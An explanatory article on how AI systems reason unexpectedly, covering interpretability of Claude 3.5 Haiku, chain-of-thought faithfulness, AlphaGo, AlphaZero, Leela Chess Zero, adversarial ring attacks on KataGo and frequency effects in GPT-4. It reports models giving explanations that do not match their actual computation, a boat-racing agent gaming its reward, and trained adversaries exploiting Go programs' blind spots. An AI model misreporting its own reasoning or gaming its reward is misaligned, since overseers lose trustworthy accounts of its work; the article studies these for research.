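# How AI systems reason in ways people do not expect

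## What makes a machine's reasoning strange?

A language model is a computer program that reads and produces text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Language models, like the programs that play chess and Go, now do much work that used to require a person to reason, but they do not necessarily do it the way a person would. Some reach correct answers by methods nobody taught them, or fail at tasks a child could manage, and a model's explanation of its own work can differ from what happened inside it. Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of such systems, has begun to show why.

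When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59, it answers 95. If the user then asks how it got there, it replies that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schoolchildren learn. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the model and found that it actually estimates the sum, works out the last digit exactly, and combines the two, which a user couldn't tell from the answer alone.

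### Results, method and account

A system's reasoning can be strange in its results, its method or its account, even when the other two are ordinary. Its results are which tasks it gets right and wrong. Its method is the computation that leads from the question to the answer. Its account is what it tells a user about how it reached the answer.

A hypothetical program might put two words in alphabetical order the way people do, by comparing the first letters, then the second letters if the first ones match, and so on. But if it relies on the numerical codes in which computers store text, where every capital letter comes before every small one, it will put "Zebra" before "apple". No child who knows the alphabet would do this, even though the program uses the same method as the child and could truthfully print "compared letter by letter".

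Suppose another program stores an enormous number of alphabetical lists and picks whichever word tends to appear nearer the top, without ever comparing letters. It makes no mistakes on everyday words. It also prints "compared letter by letter", because that is what people write when they explain alphabetical order. Its user gets correct answers and a sensible explanation but misunderstands how the program works, which will start to matter when somebody enters a surname that isn't in any of the lists.

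Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition resembles the program with the lists in that it reaches an ordinary result by an unusual method. The model's explanation of how it adds is also ordinary, and looks odd only to someone who knows the method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, and nothing forced its explanations to match its method.

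Researchers who study minds have long distinguished results from method. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study anything that processes information: the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses to approximate a solution, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and illustrate it with birds, which all face the same aerodynamic problem but solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring. Language models and people seem to differ in a similar way when they handle grammar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models exceed people at agreement (fitting a verb to its subject, for example) in sentences of increasing complexity, while processing language in strikingly different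 ways. Marr's scheme has no separate level for a system's account of its own reasoning, which is an output the system has to learn to produce like any other.

### How the systems work

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that dominates current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the position of a verb can receive information about its subject. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer *n* (leaving out some rescaling)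 as

*h*(n) = *h*(n−1) + Attention(*h*(n−1)) + MLP(*h*′(n))

where *h*(n−1) is the list that enters the layer and *h*′(n) is the list after the attention part has added its share. What comes out at the top is therefore the starting list plus everything that any layer has written into it, and from this the model computes a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It yields one token, which the model appends to the text before it starts again.

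Nobody writes the rules that the layers apply. Developers start with a network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are random. They feed it text, and a training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of these changes, the network continues text well, using methods that its developers did not choose and cannot simply look up. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such models as grown rather than built.

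Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a checker can test whether a proof is correct or whether code runs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) connects this with the steady progress of recent models in both subjects.

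The same essay traces the rise of written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type that developers train to write such text at length without being prompted. Written reasoning helps partly because every token the model writes goes back in as input, so a model that writes a page before answering runs many more forward passes on the problem than one that answers at once.

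A model's written reasoning often reads like something a tutor might say, as Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) puts it, but it may not record how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning is legible if a human reader can follow it, and faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Rewarding correct answers does not obviously encourage faithfulness. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the chances of it doing so were "not very high". Explanations that a model gives after the answer can also be legible but unfaithful, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) found that the steps in models' written reasoning depend on one another in ways that differ substantially from people's intuitions, even though writing them makes the answers more accurate.

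Game-playing programs can learn without human examples. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, starting with more or less random moves. After each game, the training procedure makes the choices that led to a win more likely and those that led to a loss less likely. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games instructive. Unlike a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing and at least sounds like a person, a program trained only through self-play learns from the rules and the final score. Nothing in its training favors moves that a human master would find natural.

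### Looking inside

The same output can come from a robust computation or a brittle shortcut, so finding out how a model produced it requires examining the model's internals. Individual neurons, the smallest units of the network, are a poor place to look because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large language models. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation.

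The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher records the network's internal activity on many texts, labels each text with some property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activity. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about that property, but the model may not use it.

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplies "Austin". A probe might well detect Texas in the model's activity. But Dallas and Texas often appear together in text, so the probe could be responding to traces of the word "Dallas". Even if the model does represent Texas, it might not use that representation and might instead complete a sentence it has memorised.

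Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had been relying on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have changed its answer, let alone to California's capital. The effects were also selective, since damping the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged.

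Two things that occur together may have a common cause, or one may be a by-product with no effect on the other. If a researcher deliberately changes one and the other changes as predicted, the by-product explanation is hard to defend. But the researcher may not have found the whole mechanism. In the Dallas case, the team also saw evidence of a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so the swap shows that the Texas step matters but not how much other processes contribute.

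Researchers need a further method to find the right features to swap. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement model", in which features that people can label replace the original model's MLPs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers use the replacement model to compute a graph of which features drove which others on a particular prompt, cut the graph down to the parts that contribute most, and test the result by intervening on the original model. This test is necessary because the replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the prompts, after the team had excluded the easy ones. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved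 from one position to another but not why the model moved it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they describe their published examples as existence proofs from a biased sample. Researchers label features in human words, but networks may also use concepts that people have no words for, a possibility that Barez and colleagues regard as underexplored. If such concepts account for much of the computation, the best-documented examples of odd methods are biased towards the parts that people recognise most easily.

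### Strange compared with what?

Calling a result or a method strange means comparing it with something, usually with people. Results are fairly easy to compare, since people and models can attempt the same tasks, and some of the errors models make turn out to resemble human ones. Ku and colleagues show that the probability judgements of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), small reasoning models tended to have difficulty with the same pieces of deliberately obscured code as human readers did (correlations of 0.30 to 0.47), but models tuned for coding or for following instructions showed almost no such tendency. The wording of a test question also matters. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion, and a model may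 have the ability but fail because of the phrasing.

The human baseline is harder to define for methods. Schools teach carrying, but many adults adding 36 and 59 in their heads will add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's procedure looks less odd compared with that shortcut than with the textbook method, and many people also use one part of it, a memorised table of one-digit sums.

Surprise is separate from strangeness because it depends on what the observer expected. Researchers at Anthropic guessed that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse word by word, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, and they set out to show that it did not plan ahead. For a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such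 planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Choosing the rhyme first is a familiar way to write a couplet, and the researchers were surprised because the model worked more like a person than they had assumed.

When GPT-4, a model now several generations old, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. No person who can count to 30 has a gap like that. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, derived an effect of this kind from the model's training objective. People write "30" more often than "29", and a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common in text, even on a task where frequency ought to be irrelevant. The gap is therefore roughly what one should expect from next-token prediction, though it would baffle anyone who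 thought of GPT-4 as a calculator.

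## What have game-playing programs done that experts did not expect?

GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 makes sense once one knows that the model learned by predicting text. Programs that play Go and chess learn by winning and losing, and some of their oddest moves have an equally simple explanation. These games are convenient for studying surprise because every game has a result and teachers have long written down what a good player should do. It is therefore usually possible to tell what an expert would have played and whether the program's choice was better. The program's choice was often better, but programs far stronger than any person have also lost to a trick that a novice can learn to stop.

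### How the programs choose a move

AlphaGo, which DeepMind used to challenge the world's best Go players, combined two neural networks with a search. A policy network selected moves by giving each legal move a probability, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games, then played thousands more against versions of itself.

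The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, uses both networks to explore how the game might continue. It starts from the position on the board, follows one move, then a reply, then an answer to the reply, and stops at the first position it has not evaluated before. The value network estimates the chance of winning there, and the search adds that estimate to a running average for every move on the path. Then it starts again from the top. Each pass counts as one visit, and a program may make thousands or even millions of visits before it moves. In the form that DeepMind used for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, the search picks at every step the move *a* with the highest value of

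*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the visits that have tried *a* so far, *P*(*a*) is its probability according to the policy network, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n*(*a*) is the number of those that tried *a*, and *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well. The second steers it towards moves that the policy network rates highly, and shrinks as the search tries them. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

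AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. It uses a single network with separate outputs for choosing moves and evaluating positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, uses the same method, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how it is trained. The policy output learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the value output learns to predict the final result. The search usually finds slightly better moves than the policy would on its own, so the policy learns from stronger play than its own.

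### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go player Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the best Go programs before 2015 had reached only the level of a good amateur. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts had thought a win against a top professional was ten years away.

In the second game, AlphaGo played the move that people remember, move 37, placing a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white one. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge, because a stone on the fifth line lets the opponent secure a good deal of territory between it and the edge. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, says on a Google Arts & Culture page that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced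 player would have chosen it. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it.

AlphaGo could produce such an estimate because its policy network first learned from human games, so its probabilities roughly tracked what a person would play. One in ten thousand was therefore a fairly good prediction of how likely a person was to play the move. It did not measure whether the move was good, which the rest of the search had to evaluate. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome so low a starting probability.

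The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that *c* is 1, that results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that the search treats an untried move as even. After a million visits to a balanced position, an obvious move that has a probability of one half and has received half of the visits gets an exploration bonus of about 0.001. An untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand gets 0.1, so the search will eventually try it. A single visit halves that bonus, and the search will then keep returning to the move only if it produces good results.

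In AlphaGo the results came partly from the value network and partly from playouts, in which a simpler, faster policy finished the game. Bailey notes that the search involves random sampling, so the same program might not have played move 37 again in a rerun of the game.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative. His first impression of the mechanism was accurate, but he had not expected that calculating probabilities could lead to a move that experts had not found in centuries of play.

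### Winning by half a point

Commentators on computer Go also had to get used to moves that looked like small mistakes because they gave up points. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, and AlphaGo's value network estimates only the chance of winning. Suppose the program is ahead and has two good moves. One would probably win by 20 points but leaves a 5% chance of losing, while the other would win by 2 points and leaves a 1% chance. The program will choose the second move, giving up the larger margin for a better chance of winning.

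People who are ahead also tend to play safe, but they usually keep a comfortable margin because they can't reliably tell a 95% chance of winning from a 99% one. A program that can usually tell them apart doesn't need that margin. Its behaviour looks strange only to someone who assumes it is trying to win by as much as possible.

In Go this literalness does no harm, because winning is the point of the game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described what can happen when the score that a program learns from differs from what its designers want. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to an account from the Manhattan Institute, they assumed that an agent blundering around the track would gradually learn to race to the finish. But the game awarded points for hitting targets along the way, and the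 agent found a lagoon with three of them. It learned to circle there endlessly, hitting the targets. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored more than it would have by finishing.

People who play a racing game know without being told that the aim is to race. The agent had only the points to learn from, and it found a very good way of getting them. OpenAI classes the failure as a misspecified reward function, which means the mistake was in the instructions rather than the learning. The researchers did not predict the result, although they knew both the game and the algorithm, but someone who had read the scoring rules carefully and noticed the lagoon might have.

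### Chess ideas that grandmasters missed

AlphaGo gave up points because it was maximising its chance of winning, but that does not explain why a shoulder hit on the fifth line was a good move in that particular position. What the program had learned about such positions was stored in its weights. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of knowledge in AlphaZero's chess and then tried to teach it to people.

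They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and that one player can teach another. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and that the activity points further in that direction when the concept is present. A concept is therefore a feature, as defined in the previous section, but one that nobody has named yet. To find candidate concepts, they used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, a large gap at that level, so the disagreements were likely to involve things the program had learned late.

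For each position the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several lines that it rejected. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*

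where *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activity at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻(*t*) the activity at the same step of a rejected line. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a compact description. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

A vector found this way might mean nothing outside the position it came from, so the team tested a simpler version of the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Vectors representing which pieces were on the board satisfied the constraint in 99% of new test cases, and vectors representing concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, did so in about 76%. Strengthening a concept's vector inside the network could also improve the network's play on puzzles about that concept, so the network seems to use at least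 some of these vectors.

The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if it could be reconstructed better from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

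The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, both as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass as new. The second half of the study partly addressed whether people already knew the concepts that passed the filter.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each first tried puzzles drawn from three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

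| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. With four puzzles per concept at each stage, the percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles after studying. No comparison group attempted the second set without studying, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. In the final round, though, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another, which suggests that the scores may understate what they had learned.

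Individual positions are perhaps more informative than the scores. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This detour, which looks like a wasted move, matters in one continuation where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pushed pawn has left Black's king exposed, and White is lost if the pawn has not moved.

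The researchers point out that provoking a pawn with a bishop and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. AlphaZero's quiet, long-term queen sacrifice, which depended on the earlier provocation, was unusual. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

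The grandmasters did not learn every concept. One concept involved giving up material for space, sometimes while leaving the king in the centre. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suspect that human players learn early to develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and then find these priorities hard to set aside. AlphaZero never had such lessons, so much of the strangeness of its chess may come from how it weighs ideas that grandmasters already have. That would also explain why they could learn some of it from a few examples.

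### Looking ahead in a single pass

A chess player who sacrifices a knight because it leads to checkmate two moves later has looked ahead. In programs like AlphaZero, the search is supposed to do this, while the network that proposes moves gets one forward pass per position. Yet even without search, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That strength is surprising if, as one might naturally guess, the network relies on a large collection of rules of thumb, such as favoring moves that attack two pieces at once. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it had learned to look ahead internally.

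The researchers studied a version of Leela that is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can inspect or change what the network stores at a particular square. Leela receives the whole board as input, unlike networks trained on lists of Othello moves, which have to infer the position from the moves. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, because they thought simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve such puzzles.

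In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn separately. If Leela looks ahead, its internal representation of h4 should contain information about the rook while the network is still choosing its knight move, and disturbing that information should make the move to g6 less likely.

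To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activity for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. This technique, called activation patching, is the same kind of intervention used on Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features. At layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination.

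The information also has to reach the decision about the first move. The attention part of each layer has several heads, which separately move information between squares. Leela has 360 heads in all. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, against the order of play. When the team removed only the connection between those two squares in this head, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

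Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that link squares a bishop's move apart and 29 that do so for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece that makes that move from carrying information away from the square where it would land. The log odds of Leela's top move dropped by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

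Finally, a probe that read the network's activity after layer 12 identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that they know the exact algorithm or that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also tested only one line of play at a time, so their results don't show whether Leela compares the best line with others, as chess players do in a full analysis.

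Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, filled in part of this gap by finding traces of the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could read the seventh only weakly, and it seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. On 609 puzzles with more than one good line, disturbing the squares for one line often led the network to choose the other, as expected if it had considered both. Leela's mechanism also varied a good deal between types of position, so it seems less uniform than the word "algorithm" suggests. The head in layer 12, for example, mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other patterns.

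Leela often doesn't play the winning move even when its look-ahead finds one. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's output stage to the activity after each layer, which shows the move it would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that met the same criteria and that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles lead to a forced checkmate.

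Repeating the earlier interventions and probes showed that the look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions, though some effects were smaller. The change happened late, mostly in the MLP of the final layer. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The later layers generally shifted Leela's choices towards protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Oddly, in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy output picked.

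To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, Leela also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment seems to improve its puzzle play more broadly as well as uncovering answers it had already found. Across that collection, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

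AlphaGo's habit of giving up points followed from what it was maximising, but Leela's safe play has a different origin. On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's training search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training would have rewarded the sacrifice if such positions had come up. Presumably they came up too rarely. Caution works well in most games, and the network also applied it in positions where it loses the win. In actual play, the full program's search usually corrects the mistake given enough visits, but it needs more of them to overrule the network's last layer.

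### The ring that KataGo does not see

Search can also fail to correct the network's mistakes. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. The opponents could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights.

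The first successful opponent won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could make it lose, and trained another opponent.

The new opponent beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent lures KataGo into building the ring, usually around a small group of the opponent's own stones, and gradually surrounds it. KataGo could save the ring with a few timely moves but plays elsewhere, and the opponent eventually captures it, which decides the game. The opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo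 used 4,096 search visits per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

The opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is terrible at Go in every other respect and loses easily to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the opponent's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. In one of those wins, he gave the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone.

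A person can see the danger by following the ring of stones around the board, noticing that they form one group under attack, and counting the empty points it has left. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) remark in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that amateurs easily learn to recognise the pattern and that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against it. In the games KataGo lost this way, its value network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture. More search helps somewhat, but the search relies on the same network to judge positions, so it can miss the threat until it reaches the capture itself. Language models similarly combine great strength with elementary mistakes.

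To investigate what goes wrong inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (groups of units that compute the same thing at every point of the board) differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This shows roughly where the network handles rings, but not what it computes there.

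KataGo's developer suggested an explanation based on the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer computes its result for a point from the points nearby. Such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might stop working on large groups. The rule seems likely to fail on a ring of stones, since information passed from stone to stone eventually comes back to where it started.

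To test whether convolution causes this weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other. It reached the level of top human players. A retrained version of the ring attack still won 78% of games against it, and even the original version, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5%. Convolution is therefore probably not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

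The researchers' remaining hypothesis is that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never learn that a ring of stones can be captured. That would also fit with the attack working, less reliably, on other Go programs trained in a similar way, but nobody has yet shown directly that self-play is the cause.

After the problem became known, KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The table shows how well this and later defences held up against opponents that could adapt to them. The first three results come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

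| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | Unnecessary gifts | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
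| KataGo, May 2024, with recent attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last opponent of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Training KataGo on rings stopped the original opponent almost completely. When the version that had been through nine rounds used 4,096 visits, the new opponent's win rate against it fell from 81% to 4%. But each defended program still lost to some opponent trained specifically against it, and the new opponent needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into KataGo's defence. The latest of these networks dates from 2024, so a current version of KataGo may well be harder to beat.

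The attack with gifts is the only one in the table that does not involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

The ring attacks are in some ways more puzzling, because they are all so similar. The ring gets larger or longer, or the stones inside it form a different shape. To a human player these differences are slight, and every version is about as easy to defend against as the last. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, often very well, but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix this, but in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power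 as teaching KataGo to resist them.

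## Why do language models fail easy questions and solve hard ones?

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved a geometry problem from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems, in 100% of attempts. In a triangle ABC with known sides, the bisector of the angle at B meets the opposite side at X. A circle passes through A, B and X, and another point on it, Y, is as far from C as X is. The task is to find where the line through X and Y crosses the side BC.

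The later GPT-5.4 did much worse on questions about trips that are pointless unless you bring some object, such as whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Says Walk* that GPT-5.4 chose the option that would bring the object only 47% of the time.

A model that succeeds at tasks people find hard but fails at tasks they find easy is said to have uneven performance or a jagged profile. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, suggest that models may reach correct answers by mechanisms fundamentally different from human reasoning. One of their examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer the reverse question. The best-documented failures seem to have several causes, though, and the best understood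 is how often something appears in text.

### Common and rare text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace GPT-4's difficulty in counting to 29, along with many other effects, to autoregression, the task of predicting the next word. They compare these effects with human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a spine that evolved for life on four legs. They expected performance to depend on how common the correct output and the task are and, to a lesser degree, on how common the input is, even for deterministic tasks, which have exactly one right answer.

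The argument for the effect of the output uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, a model has to find the most probable output, which is the one that maximises

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor measures how well a possible output fits the input, and the second measures how probable that output is in text generally. In a deterministic task only the right answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer and the second should make no difference. But a network never learns the first factor perfectly. It gives some wrong answers a value slightly above zero, so a common wrong answer can score higher overall than a rare right one.

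Shift ciphers show how this works. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Suppose a model is decoding a sentence about building "a bridge of their bjy". The correct answer is "owl", but because the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, it treats "owl" as only 20 times as good a match for the code as "own". If "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after those words, multiplying the two factors favours "own" by 500 to 1. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did decode this sentence with "own" at the end. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it does.

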